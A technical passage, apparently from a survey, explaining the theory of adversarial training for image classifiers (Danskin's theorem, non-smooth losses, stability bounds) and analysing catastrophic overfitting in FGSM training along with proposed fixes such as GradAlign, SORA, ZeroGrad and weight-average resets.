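At the origin, δ = +1 and δ = −1 both give a loss of 0, so both are worst perturbations. Suppose the attacker returns δ = +1. The weight gradient is then (2, 1), and a step of size t against it leads to θ = (−2t, −t). There, δ = +1 gives a loss of −5t, but δ = −1 gives 4t − t = 3t. The attacker therefore switches to δ = −1, and the adversarial loss rises from 0 to 3t for any t > 0.

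By Danskin's theorem, the slope in the direction −(2, 1) is 3, the larger of −5, from δ = +1, and 3, from δ = −1. The mistake was to use only one maximiser, when the theorem takes the maximum over all of them. The loss still has a descent direction. The average of the two gradients, (2, 1) and (−2, 1), is (0, 1), and a step of size t against it lowers the loss by t.

Latorre and colleagues turn this into a training method called Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi). It computes several adversarial examples for the same input and looks for the combination of their weight gradients that gives the steepest descent. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), which describes a version for language tasks, explains that the combination's coefficients are non-negative and sum to 1, and that the method approximates the full set of maximisers with a finite sample of adversarial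 examples.

Latorre and colleagues report that, on CIFAR-10, DDi improved robustness faster than PGD early in training, and more stably, in networks with smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation (a layer that rescales activations using the statistics of the batch). Most image classifiers use batch normalisation and the ReLU activation, max(0, z). PGD training still performed better on these networks, and Latorre and colleagues say that current theory cannot explain why.

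Exact ties are rare, but near-ties could cause a similar problem. If θ₁ = a > 0 in the example, δ = +1 is the only worst perturbation and the gradient (2, 1) is correct, but a step against it still raises the loss if t exceeds 4a/3. In another lecture, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, Cevher presents evidence that near-ties are common in practice. Attacks on the same image from different random starting points end at clearly different perturbations with similarly high losses.

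Cevher, a co-author of the DDi paper, nevertheless remarks in *Mathematics of Data* that the lack of descent does not seem to matter in practice. The example suggests one reason. After the bad step, the attacker returns δ = −1, the gradient is (−2, 1), and the next step leads to (0, −2t), where the loss is −2t. Two steps against the average gradient would have reached the same point, so training has in effect averaged the maximisers over time, without extra computation.

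*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) states the convex form of Danskin's theorem, in which the gradient at any single maximiser is a valid subgradient (the slope of a line or plane that touches the loss and never rises above it). In convex problems, subgradient methods converge with suitably shrinking steps, even though some steps raise the loss. The adversarial loss of a deep network isn't convex in its weights, so the averaging is only a plausible explanation there.

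### Bounds for deep networks

Without a formula for the worst perturbation, the analysis has to bound how fast the weight gradient can change. Suppose that δ₁ and δ₂ are the worst perturbations of an input x for the weights θ₁ and θ₂. Adding and subtracting the gradient at the mixed point (x + δ₁, θ₂) gives

$$\|\nabla f(\theta_1)-\nabla f(\theta_2)\|\le L_{\theta\theta}\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|+L_{\theta x}\|\delta_1-\delta_2\| .$$

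The constant L_θθ bounds how fast the ordinary weight gradient changes with the weights, and L_θx bounds how fast it changes with the input. Liu and colleagues replace the distance between the perturbations at θ₁ and θ₂ with its largest possible value, 2ε. The resulting term, 2εL_θx, does not shrink as θ₁ approaches θ₂, so the bound allows the gradient to jump, and a larger budget allows a larger jump. They define L_θx using the same norm for input distances as for the budget. With ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, L_θx can be up to 55 times as large as it would be with Euclidean distances.

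Kanai and colleagues object that a bound with a constant term doesn't prove that the loss is non-smooth. If the worst perturbation changes at most C times as fast as the weights, the adversarial loss is smooth with constant L_θθ + C·L_θx. Liu and colleagues do also say that the kinks occur at weights where the worst perturbation changes abruptly. How often that happens, and under which budgets, is still an open question.

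For linear classification with two classes, Kanai and colleagues derive exactly how the perturbation depends on the weights. Under an ℓ2 budget, the perturbation changes by at most ε/m per unit change in the weights, where m is the smallest length that the weight vector takes, so the loss is smooth away from the origin. If training starts from a loss below its value at zero weights, and each update lowers the loss, the weights never reach the origin. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the perturbation stays constant until some weight changes sign, and then one of its coordinates jumps by 2ε. Between sign changes, the smoothness constant of the ℓ∞ loss is therefore just L_θθ, which is smaller than the constant for the ℓ2 loss.

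The analysis for general models starts from a local maximum of the loss over perturbations. If the maximum lies strictly inside the budget and the loss curves downwards there by at least μ in every direction, the perturbation moves at a rate of at most L_θx/μ as the weights change, and the adversarial loss is locally smooth with constant L_θθ + L_θx²/μ. A similar argument works on the surface of an ℓ2 ball, but it fails for ℓ∞ because that norm isn't twice differentiable. Even so, the ℓ∞ loss doesn't have kinks everywhere. When the single worst perturbation is at a corner of the box and no entry of the input gradient there is zero, a small enough change in the weights leaves it at that corner.

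Many defences try to flatten the loss as a function of the input. Kanai and colleagues point out that this reduces μ, the denominator in the constant L_θx²/μ, so the worst perturbation can move faster when the weights change, and the outer minimisation may become harder.

An ℓ2 budget doesn't guarantee smoothness either. Kanai and colleagues acknowledge that a network's loss can have several local maxima around one input. If a change in the weights changes which maximum is highest, the worst-case perturbation jumps from one to the other under any norm. The example with 2|θ₁| + θ₂ contained no sign function, and its kink came entirely from such a jump. Smoothing the attack step cannot remove such kinks from the true adversarial loss.

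The effect of the kinks also depends on the data. In the linear classifier, all the examples have the same kinks, so averaging doesn't shrink them. In a deep network, each example will usually have its kinks at different weights. The average loss over N examples then has many more kinks, but each is about N times smaller, so the average may look fairly smooth at the scale of a training step. The bounds above don't capture this because they allow for all the examples having kinks at the same weights.

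### What this does to convergence

For a smooth loss, stochastic gradient descent with bounded noise eventually drives the gradient towards zero. With a perfect attacker, Liu and colleagues can only show that the gradient is unlikely to stay far above 2εL_θx. By their bound, its norm exceeds 4εL_θx with a probability below one third, and 10εL_θx with a probability below 5%. At 2εL_θx the bound on the probability is 1, so it gives no information. These are upper bounds, so they do not prove that the gradients stay large.

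Their experiments, with LeNet networks on MNIST and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, are consistent with this. With larger budgets, training took longer to escape its starting region, ended with larger gradients and settled in sharper minima. Varying the budget periodically, with a warm-up, gave better robust accuracy than a fixed budget and made training less sensitive to the learning rate. But a larger budget also makes the classification task harder, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of the kinks.

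Stronger convergence guarantees usually require stronger assumptions about the attacker's problem. Wang and colleagues' 2019 proof assumes that the loss has Lipschitz gradients and is strongly concave in the perturbation, meaning that it curves downwards by at least some μ > 0 throughout the budget. The average squared gradient norm then falls as 1/√T over T updates, down to a floor that depends on how far the attack is from optimal. Strong concavity removes the non-smoothness because it gives each input a single worst perturbation, which moves continuously with the weights even when the budget is an ℓ∞ box.

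The assumption that the loss is strongly concave in the perturbation is hard to defend. The logistic loss of a linear classifier is convex in the perturbation, which is why its worst perturbations lie at corners of the box. A plain ReLU network divides the input space into regions and is linear within each one, so the usual classification loss is convex in the perturbation there. FGSM relies on the loss being close to linear across the box, and a linear function has no curvature. Subtracting a large enough quadratic penalty on the perturbation can make a smooth loss strongly concave, but it changes the problem that training solves.

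ReLU's slope jumps at zero, so the weight gradient of a ReLU network can jump even without an attack, and L_θθ and L_θx need not be finite. In a review published by NeurIPS (2020), a reviewer objected that Liu and colleagues' theory therefore doesn't explain abrupt gradient changes in ReLU networks. Liu and colleagues reply in the paper that their bound on the gradient change still grows with ε for ReLU, and that the theory covers smooth activations such as sigmoid and tanh. ReLU networks nevertheless train well on clean images with a non-smooth loss, which is some reason to doubt that a lack of smoothness alone prevents successful training.

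### Non-smoothness and overfitting

A second line of theory connects the kinks to generalisation, the difference between performance on training and test data. It uses uniform stability, a measure of how much replacing one training example can change the trained model's loss. If the change is always small, the expected gap between training and test loss is small too.

A kink in the loss can make training less stable by pushing apart two runs whose weights differ only slightly. For example, suppose two runs have weights t = 0.01 and t = −0.01, and each takes a gradient step on the same example with a learning rate of 0.1. On the smooth loss t², the step brings the weights closer together, to 0.008 and −0.008. On |t|, which has a kink at 0, the step moves them to −0.09 and 0.09, nine times as far apart as before.

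Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, build this into a bound. They use J = 2εL_θx for the largest jump that Liu and colleagues' bound allows, G for the largest possible weight gradient, γ for the learning rate and N for the number of training examples. If the adversarial loss is convex in the weights and γ is small enough, the expected generalisation gap after T steps is at most

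$$G\Big(J+\frac{2G}{N}\Big)\gamma T .$$

The term with N comes from the steps that draw the replaced example, and it shrinks as the training set grows. The term with J comes from jumps on examples that both runs share, so more data doesn't reduce it.

Xiao and colleagues argue that earlier analyses missed the role of the budget. One assumed a strongly concave inner problem, which makes the adversarial loss smooth and gives the same bound as standard training. Xing and colleagues (2021) instead applied a general result for non-smooth convex losses. Their bound on the distance between the two runs' weights grows as Gγ√T + GγT/N, which doesn't depend on ε and so stays large even as ε goes to zero. Xiao and colleagues replace Gγ√T with JγT, which goes to zero with ε. The new bound is tighter only while T is below about (G/J)², because T grows faster than √T. They also prove that the distance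 can grow at least as fast as Jγ√T in the worst case.

Xiao and colleagues use the bound to explain robust overfitting, in which robust test accuracy slowly declines while robust training accuracy is still rising. This is a different problem from catastrophic overfitting, and it also affects PGD training. More training steps reduce the optimisation error but increase the term GJγT, so there is a best time to stop, and it comes earlier when ε is larger. Averaging the weights during training halves their bound on the generalisation gap.

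They trained networks with ℓ∞ PGD on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), using a fixed learning rate and budgets from 2 to 10 brightness steps. Robust test accuracy fell faster at larger budgets, as the bound predicts. Their results with a learning rate that dropped tenfold after 100 epochs fit the bound less well, because the decline began at around epoch 100, just when the term GJγT should have started to grow ten times more slowly. As in Liu and colleagues' experiments, changing ε changes both the size of the jumps and the difficulty of the task. A cleaner test would hold the budget fixed and vary only the smoothness.

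The bound depends little on the choice of attack step. It uses the same J for every norm, apart from the value of L_θx. Xiao and colleagues extend it to imperfect attacks by replacing ε with ε + Δ, where Δ is the distance between the perturbation used and the worst one. Since Δ is at most 2ε, even the weakest attack raises the bound by no more than a factor of three. That is far too little to explain how an FGSM-trained network can have 95% accuracy under FGSM and 0% under PGD.

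## Catastrophic overfitting and the fixes that keep the sign

An FGSM-trained network with no robustness to PGD usually had some earlier in training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded the change in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. Until about epoch 23, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% above the loss under FGSM, so a single step was nearly as effective as a multi-step attack. Then, within one epoch, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

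Wong and colleagues found in 2020 that a random start could prevent this collapse at 8/255. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's runs, a random start raised the largest budget at which FGSM training worked only from 6/255 to 9/255, and at 10/255 PGD accuracy was zero again. "Free" adversarial training and two-step PGD training also collapsed, at larger budgets. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, plain FGSM training did not collapse at budgets of 2/255 and 4/255.

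### The collapse batch by batch

Most training logs record accuracy once per epoch, which is too infrequent to show how the collapse unfolds. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, retrained a ResNet-18 with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and saved the weights every 100 batches, along with their exponential moving average, in which each new batch counts for 0.05%. All three runs collapsed between epochs 19 and 21.

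Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the training attack's direction and a PGD direction fell from 0.82 to 0.00. If both perturbations were at corners of the box, this would mean that the share of pixel values on which their signs agreed fell from 91% to half, the same as for two random corners. The averaged weights kept a PGD accuracy of 44–46% throughout.

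Pan also measured the cosine every 50 batches to see whether it gave early warning of catastrophic overfitting. It declined from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before PGD accuracy fell. The warning may be shorter than this suggests, because the curves are smoothed, which can make a sudden drop look gradual, and in the run above the cosine was still 0.82 at the last checkpoint before overfitting.

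After the collapse, FGSM no longer finds harmful perturbations, so the network is in effect training on clean images, which would explain why its clean accuracy improves. A weak multi-step attack can also miss the problem. Accuracy under three steps of 2/255 rose to 86% while ten-step PGD was defeating the network. Because of this gradient masking, short PGD attacks are a poor check on single-step training.

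Images lose their robustness at different times. In Pan's validation set of 1,000 images, 16% of those that were robust at first lost their robustness at least 100 batches before the median image. The clean versions of these images had smaller margins, meaning that the correct class's score was closer to the next best. Images failed in partly the same order in an independently trained network, with a rank correlation of 0.48.

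Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, links the onset of catastrophic overfitting to "abnormal" adversarial examples, on which the attack step lowers the loss instead of raising it. Training on them distorts the decision boundary further, which produces more of them. This feedback would explain why the collapse is so fast, but not why the first abnormal examples appear. Lin reports that suppressing these examples prevents the collapse.

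### Loss of local linearity

To see how well FGSM's linear approximation holds, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how much the input gradient changes when noise η, drawn uniformly from the box, is added to the image:

$$\text{gradient alignment}=\mathbb{E}\,\cos\big(\nabla_x\ell(x,y;\theta),\ \nabla_x\ell(x+\eta,y;\theta)\big).$$

The alignment is 1 if the loss is linear in the box and about 0 if the gradients at the two points are unrelated. It was 0.85 at the start of training, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion prove that it is at least 0.5 for very wide one-layer convolutional networks with random weights. The measured alignment later fell from 0.95 to 0.05 in the same epoch as the collapse, so FGSM training can destroy the high alignment that suits it at the start.

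A network with a single layer of four filters shows how this can happen. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained it with FGSM at 10/255, one filter became an edge detector that strongly amplifies differences between neighbouring pixels. Its outputs on a clean image were mostly negative, so the ReLU after it set them to zero. A little noise pushed nearly half of them above zero. The noisy image therefore activated a different set of ReLUs and had a very different gradient. Setting this filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find particular filters responsible in deep networks.

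In the same paper, Andriushchenko and Flammarion ran the best available test of the sign's role. They ran ten-step PGD and then moved every entry of the result to −ε or +ε, so that the network trained only on corners of the box. The entries of these perturbations jump between −ε and +ε, just as FGSM's do, but training did not collapse. At 8/255, robust accuracy under PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts was 50.64%, against 50.48% for ordinary PGD training and 0.00% for FGSM. The jumps are therefore not enough to cause the collapse. Unlike ten-step PGD, FGSM could not find the right corner once the loss had become curved.

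This result also counts against Wong and colleagues' explanation that the random start helps by giving the network more varied perturbations. Andriushchenko and Flammarion attribute its benefit to shorter perturbations, on which the linear approximation is more accurate. With the recommended step size, the noise and clipping reduce the average length to about that of an FGSM step of 7/255. With early stopping, plain FGSM reached 36.35% robust accuracy with the full step of 8/255 and 45.35% with a step of 7/255, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start.

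### Fitting to one step size

A network could also learn to resist perturbations of exactly the size it trains on. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) took a collapsed network trained at 8/255 and varied the length of the FGSM step at test time. Accuracy was low at 2/255 and high again at 6/255, rather than falling steadily as the step grew. With the step reversed, it was high at 2/255 and low at 6/255. The network had thus become vulnerable at points on the line between the clean image and the perturbed image used in training.

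Teymourian and colleagues call this epsilon overfitting and argue that fixed perturbation sizes and directions make the collapse worse. They dispute the claim that random starts work because they shorten the perturbations. N-FGSM, a variant that uses more noise and does not clip to the budget, also avoids many collapses, although its perturbations are not shorter.

A fixed perturbation size is not enough to cause catastrophic overfitting either. In the corner experiment, every entry of every perturbation had magnitude ε, and training remained stable. The fixed size seems to do harm only when a single gradient also sets the direction, because the network can then make the loss low at the one point the attack reaches and leave it high nearby.

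The sign's jump plays no particular part in this explanation, but the magnitudes that it discards might. Suppose, for simplicity, that the curvature of the loss acts on each pixel separately. Moving pixel i by ε in the direction of its gradient then changes the loss by

$$\varepsilon|g_i|+\tfrac12\varepsilon^2H_{ii},$$

where H_ii is the curvature along that pixel. The move lowers the loss if H_ii is below −2|g_i|/ε. At 8/255, a pixel with a gradient of 1 needs a curvature below −64 for this to happen, while one with a gradient of 0.001 needs only −0.064. The sign step moves both pixels by the full ε, so it is most likely to overshoot at the pixels that matter least.

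Teymourian and colleagues use a similar argument to explain why *ZeroGrad*, which leaves the coordinates with the smallest gradients unperturbed, helps prevent the collapse. Their general version is less convincing because it pairs each pixel's gradient with a principal curvature direction, which usually mixes many pixels. Still, the simple case makes it plausible that equal step sizes contribute to the collapse. An attack step could remove this problem without being continuous, as *ZeroGrad* does by switching coordinates off at a threshold.

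### A drift that the training loss barely registers

Pan looked for the cause of the collapse in the weights. He took 12 checkpoints from around the collapse and, for each, moved the weights in a straight line from their moving average to their current values, recomputing the training attack along the way. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level on every line. On the six lines from after the collapse, PGD accuracy fell by 69–77%, and the sharp drop began 60–80% of the way along. The collapsed end of these lines did not have a lower training loss than the robust end.

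On this account, the weights drift in a direction where the training loss is almost flat, so its gradient does little to bring them back. The collapse is therefore not a move to a better minimum. Pan sketches how such a direction could exist. If the last layer increases the correct class's lead without changing any prediction, clean accuracy stays the same, but the loss gradient shrinks exponentially and short attacks stall.

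The loss may be less flat than the 7.5% figure suggests. Pan's training setup uses label smoothing of 0.4, which spreads 40% of each label's probability over the classes. With ten classes, the loss then cannot fall below about 1.4, while a network that gives every class equal probability has a loss of 2.3. At a typical loss of, say, 1.9, a band of 7.5% on either side covers about a third of the range between those two values. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run, FGSM accuracy doubled during the collapse, which is hard to reconcile with a training loss that barely moved.

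Pan's explanation for the robustness of the averaged weights also has a gap. He argues that the drift is mostly a random walk caused by gradient noise, and that averaging cancels it. Averaging cancels independent errors, but the positions of a random walk are not independent, and the variance of their running average still grows in proportion to the number of steps, about a third as fast as the variance of the positions themselves. A simpler explanation is that the average changes slowly. After 100 batches, the new weights make up only 5% of it, so it could hardly have followed a collapse that took fewer batches than that.

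What later happened to the averaged weights fits this. In a published benchmark, the current weights collapsed in 11 CIFAR-10 runs. The averaged weights collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later in four of those runs and survived to the end in the other seven. In all nine CIFAR-100 runs that Pan could recover, the averaged weights also collapsed, 1 to 29 epochs after the current weights.

Sign flips could contribute to such a drift, because each one changes the weight gradient abruptly and so adds noise. Pan did not vary the attack step while holding its strength fixed, so his runs cannot test this. He also acknowledges that the drift in plain FGSM training has a persistent direction, which noise alone would not produce. The batch-level record of plain FGSM training is therefore better evidence that the weights drift than that noise causes the drift.

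### Shortcuts and triggers

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, propose that collapsed networks resemble backdoored classifiers, which respond to a planted pattern, called a trigger, but behave normally on other images. FGSM uses the true label to compute its perturbation, so the perturbation can carry a faint pattern specific to the class. A network that learns to detect this pattern can classify FGSM examples correctly without becoming robust. Lin similarly describes the collapse as the formation of "pseudo-robust shortcuts", and disrupts them by perturbing the weights during training.

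To test for such patterns, Zhao and colleagues kept a running average of the perturbation signs for each class and added a term to the training loss meant to push new perturbations away from it. At a budget of 16/255 on CIFAR-10, FGSM training with a random start ended with 0% accuracy under 50-step PGD. With the added term, it ended with 21.0%, though clean accuracy fell from 80.8% to 73.3%. However, the published formula applies the term to the sign of the input gradient, whose derivative is zero, so the term would not change the weights under ordinary backpropagation. Either the code differs from the formula or something else stabilised the training.

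Experiments on "unlearnable" data sets give better support. These data sets contain images with added patterns that match their labels, so a network learns the patterns and fails on clean images. Zhao and colleagues had found weights far from their layer's average in collapsed networks, so they added a penalty on such weights. The penalty kept all three of their adversarial training runs stable at 16/255. It also raised clean accuracy on an unlearnable version of CIFAR-10 from 17.5% to 86.7% when the added patterns were at most 4/255. With patterns of 8/255, accuracy reached only 46.6%, so the similarity may hold only for faint triggers.

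Other findings fit this explanation less well. If FGSM's perturbations carried consistent triggers, those for images of the same class should resemble one another. Zhao and colleagues found that they were less alike than the perturbations from PGD training, although the network's predictions on them were more uniform. They also suspect that the outlying weights form the shortcut, whereas Pan found that the damage was widespread. Restoring the most-changed groups of weights to their pre-collapse values raised PGD accuracy only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% for the healthy network.

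A shortcut requires a perturbation that depends predictably on the label. A smooth single-step attack could also produce such a perturbation, so the sign function's jump is incidental. The sign might still make a faint pattern easier to learn by amplifying it, but none of these experiments isolates that effect.

The four explanations are mostly compatible. A network could gradually learn a shortcut that works only at one step size, and the loss around its inputs would become strongly curved in the process. The breakdown of linearity has the clearest experimental support, because restoring accurate corners stopped the collapse without changing how the perturbation jumps.

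### GradAlign

Andriushchenko and Flammarion turn their measure of linearity into a penalty called GradAlign. Training minimises the usual loss on FGSM examples plus

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[1-\cos\big(\nabla_x\ell(x,y;\theta),\ \nabla_x\ell(x+\eta,y;\theta)\big)\Big],$$

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The cosine doesn't depend on the length of the gradients, so a network cannot satisfy the penalty simply by making them smaller. It has to keep their direction stable across the box, which is what FGSM needs.

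Reducing the penalty requires ∂g/∂θ, the derivative of the input gradient with respect to the weights. The zero derivative of the sign removes this quantity from the implicit term. GradAlign obtains it without differentiating through the attack, because the penalty uses the gradients themselves and not their signs. It computes the input gradients at x and x + η, then differentiates the cosine between them with respect to the weights, a procedure called double backpropagation.

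GradAlign's attack takes a single step, but training with it took about three times as long as with FGSM. That would be enough time for five-step PGD training, based on the number of passes through the network.

In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, GradAlign prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 at every budget up to 16/255, and at 24/255 and 32/255. Clean accuracy matched that of ten-step PGD training. Training for 200 epochs did not bring the collapse back, though robust overfitting lowered robust accuracy slightly after 30 epochs. Adding the penalty to two-step PGD training also prevented collapse there.

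Zhao and colleagues got a very different result at 16/255, where GradAlign collapsed in all three of their runs and ended with 0% PGD accuracy. A different training schedule or penalty strength might account for the conflict, which is still unexplained. The conflict means that GradAlign's protection at large budgets depends on more than the penalty itself.

Teymourian and colleagues object that GradAlign also constrains the network in random directions, which attacks seldom use, and that this lowers clean accuracy. The penalty does measure the gradient only at random points, so it gives little direct information about the corner that FGSM reaches.

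### SORA's alignment measure and random steps

SORA, from Teymourian and colleagues, measures linearity in the direction of the attack and adjusts the step size accordingly. Single-step training already computes an input gradient g for the attack. It then runs a backward pass from the loss on the attacked image to update the weights, and continuing this pass by one layer gives the input gradient g′ at that image in almost no extra time. The cosine between g and g′ is called PertAlign.

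For small steps, 1 − PertAlign grows with the square of the step size and with the curvature that turns the gradient along the step. In one FGSM run, PertAlign and gradient alignment both began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated. PertAlign takes much less computation than gradient alignment.

The step-size rule uses a related quantity. Let p = sign(g). At the start of the attack, the loss rises along p at the rate p·g = ‖g‖₁, and at the end it rises at the rate p·g′. Their ratio is

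$$v=\frac{p\cdot g'}{\|g\|_1}.$$

If v is 1, the slope has not changed. If v is 0, the loss has reached a peak, and if v is negative, the step has passed it. When the loss is quadratic along p, the slope falls at a constant rate, so the peak is at α/(1 − v), where α is the length of the step.

In practice, SORA replaces α in this formula with the constant 0.02 and limits the result to twice the budget:

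$$\alpha^*=\min\Big(2\varepsilon,\ \frac{0.02}{1-v}\Big)\quad\text{for } v<1,$$

with α* = 2ε if v is 1 or more. At a budget of 8/255, the limit of 16/255 applies whenever v is above 0.68. A value of 0.5 gives a step of about 10/255, and 0 gives about 5/255. The constant makes this a rule of thumb instead of the exact peak. SORA also computes v as a moving average over earlier batches, in which the latest counts for 5%, and applies the resulting step size to the next batch. This saves a second attack step but assumes that the curvature is similar across images.

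SORA's attack starts from uniform noise in the box. It then moves each pixel value in the direction of its gradient's sign, by a separate random distance between 0 and α*. It clips the result only to the valid range of pixel values, not to the perturbation budget.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, α* stayed at its limit for almost the whole run. If the signs are independent of the noise, the root-mean-square length of the perturbation is then 1.29 times that of FGSM before clipping, and half of the pixel values move by more than ε. A sign flip moves a pixel value by 2ε on average, as in FGSM. Training still remained stable. Shorter perturbations and smaller jumps cannot explain this, so variety in the perturbations is a more likely reason on this data set.

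The ablation study points to a different ingredient. Teymourian and colleagues removed parts of SORA on PathMNIST, a set of medical images on which single-step training collapses more easily:

| Version of SORA | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 84.69% | 45.56% |
| Without random step sizes | 85.67% | 45.35% |
| With the step size clamped | 86.82% | 34.08% |
| Without the adaptive step size | 89.93% | 17.23% |

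Removing the random step sizes made almost no difference, while removing the adaptive rule lowered accuracy by 28 percentage points. On these images, SORA therefore seems to work mainly by responding to curvature. This result fits the linearity explanation at least as well as the idea that networks overfit to one step size.

### Resetting the weights to their average

Pan keeps the sign step and repairs the weights after a collapse instead of preventing it. At the end of each epoch, the training program measures PGD-10 accuracy on 1,000 validation images. If accuracy is more than eight percentage points below its best value so far, the program replaces the weights with their moving average and continues training. It does this at most five times, waiting at least three epochs between resets.

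The threshold comes from past runs. Over 600 epochs of healthy training, accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best, while in the first bad epoch of every collapse it dropped by at least 9.6 points. Resetting early matters because the average gradually absorbs the collapsed weights. In one run, a threshold of eight points triggered a reset after the first bad epoch, and the network finished with 50.6% accuracy under AutoAttack. With a threshold of ten, the same run reset one epoch later and finished with 7.9%.

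Several controls suggest that the benefit comes from the reset itself. Resetting the same run at a fixed epoch, without any detector, gave 50.0%, though choosing that epoch requires knowing when the collapse will happen. Pulling the weights towards their average throughout training was less reliable. A weak pull failed in one of five runs, and a pull 2.5 times as strong ruined training because it also held back useful changes.

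The reset isn't enough to fix plain FGSM training, where the average drifts as well. The best result there was 38.3%, about what the benchmark had already obtained with averaged weights. Pan therefore combines the reset with a different training loss, which penalises differences between the network's output scores on the clean and attacked versions of each image. The loss penalises both the squared size of each image's difference and the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of the matrix formed by the whole batch's differences. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs with this loss still collapsed without the reset, and none of the four collapsed with it.

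Only one of those four runs needed resets, and the paper gives the number as both three and four. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, none of the runs in the main results needed any, so the results there come entirely from the training loss. Four successes out of four are weak evidence, since Pan calculates that they are compatible with a collapse rate as high as 53%.

The reset adds no passes through the network, because the benchmark already measures validation accuracy to choose the final checkpoint. But the modified loss needs a third forward pass per batch. A complete run took 1.05 hours, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 hours for the fastest competitive methods and about 2 hours for PGD training.

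The reset could not have caught the failure of one unguarded run. Its PGD accuracy on the validation images stayed at 59% until the end of training, but its accuracy on the test images fell to 26% under 50-step PGD and below 8% under AutoAttack.

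## Attack steps that keep gradient magnitudes

The fixes described so far keep the sign step. Other methods replace it with a rule that moves a coordinate less when its gradient entry is small, so a change of sign no longer moves the coordinate across the whole box. An example with a single weight shows the benefits and drawbacks of this rule.

### One weight and a tanh

Take the loss θδ, where θ is the weight and δ can be anything between −ε and ε. The input gradient is θ, so the sign step is ε sign(θ) and the adversarial loss is ε|θ|, with a kink at 0. Now replace the sign with tanh, an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1:

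$$\delta=\varepsilon\tanh(\theta/\tau),\qquad L_\tau(\theta)=\varepsilon\,\theta\tanh(\theta/\tau).$$

The constant τ sets the width of the curve. At |θ| = τ the step uses 76% of the budget, and beyond 3τ it uses more than 99%. (Adding noise to the gradient before taking its sign gives curves of this kind on average.)

The new loss is smooth, with a curvature of 2ε/τ at 0, but the attack is weaker. The loss falls short of ε|θ| by at most about 0.28ετ, at |θ| ≈ 0.64τ, where the step uses only 56% of the budget. Making τ ten times smaller cuts the maximum shortfall tenfold and raises the curvature at 0 tenfold, so their product is about 0.56ε² for every τ. If τ is very small, the loss bends almost as sharply at 0 as it did with the kink, and if τ is very large, the attack has almost no effect.

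Training can hold δ fixed or differentiate through it. The two weight gradients are

$$\varepsilon\tanh(\theta/\tau)\quad\text{and}\quad \varepsilon\Big[\tanh(\theta/\tau)+\frac{\theta}{\tau}\big(1-\tanh^2(\theta/\tau)\big)\Big].$$

Near θ = 0, the full gradient is twice the gradient with δ held fixed. The difference between them, the implicit term, peaks in magnitude at 0.45ε around |θ| = 0.77τ and shrinks as |θ| grows. Training with δ held fixed still reaches the correct minimum here, because ε tanh(θ/τ) is the exact gradient of another smooth function, ετ log cosh(θ/τ), whose minimum is also at 0. In a deep network, the update with δ held fixed need not be the gradient of any function.

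The factor of two also affects how large τ has to be. With learning rate γ, training on the sign step eventually makes the weight oscillate across zero in steps of γε. With tanh, the weight settles at zero only if τ is larger than γε/2 when δ is held fixed, or γε when training differentiates through δ. For γ = 0.1 and ε = 8/255, these limits are about 0.0016 and 0.0031. Below them, the weight keeps oscillating even though the loss is mathematically smooth. This does little harm in this example, raising the loss by at most 0.0001.

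### Why a fixed τ fails

A single τ has to suit thousands of input-gradient entries for every image. *Staircase Sign Method for Boosting Adversarial Attacks* mentions entries as small as 10⁻⁹. If τ is 0.001, an image with gradient entries around 0.1 gets the ordinary sign step, while one with entries around 0.00001 moves by 1% of the budget. As with a fixed multiple of the gradient, the attack is weak on images that the model classifies confidently. Lowering τ until the attack works on those images turns it back into the sign step on nearly all the others.

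The same problem arises in choosing the step size α when an attack adds α times the raw gradient and clips the result. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking PGD Attack*, searched over values of α from 1 to 30,000. For a single step, the perturbation is linear in the gradient until it is clipped at ±ε, so ε/α plays the role of τ. At ε = 8/255, the search covers widths from 0.03 down to one millionth.

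Setting τ separately for each image, say in proportion to the mean absolute gradient entry, removes the dependence on gradient scale. But any step that depends only on the gradient's direction has to jump where the whole gradient is zero. In the one-weight example, the mean is |θ|, so θ/τ is a constant times the sign of θ and the full jump returns. The jump matters little with 3,072 entries, because they are hardly ever all zero at once, and each entry can still pass through zero smoothly while the others stay large.

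### Dropping the weakest coordinates

*ZeroGrad* keeps the sign but ignores the smallest gradient entries. For each image it sets a threshold t at the q-quantile of the absolute entries, and then uses

$$\delta_i=\begin{cases}\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i) & \text{if } |g_i|\ge t,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

On CIFAR-10, q is 0.35, so the attack drops 35% of the entries. In training, the attack starts from a random point and takes a step of 2ε before clipping. This step is large enough to move every retained coordinate to the boundary from any starting value, while the dropped coordinates stay at their random starting values.

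By ignoring some gradient entries, ZeroGrad reduces the rise in the linearised loss by at most ε times the sum of their absolute values. If the gradient entries are normally distributed, this bound is about 10% of the full rise. Ordinary FGSM with a random start and a step of 1.25ε loses about 14% with a perturbation of almost the same Euclidean length, so ZeroGrad raises the linearised loss slightly more for its length.

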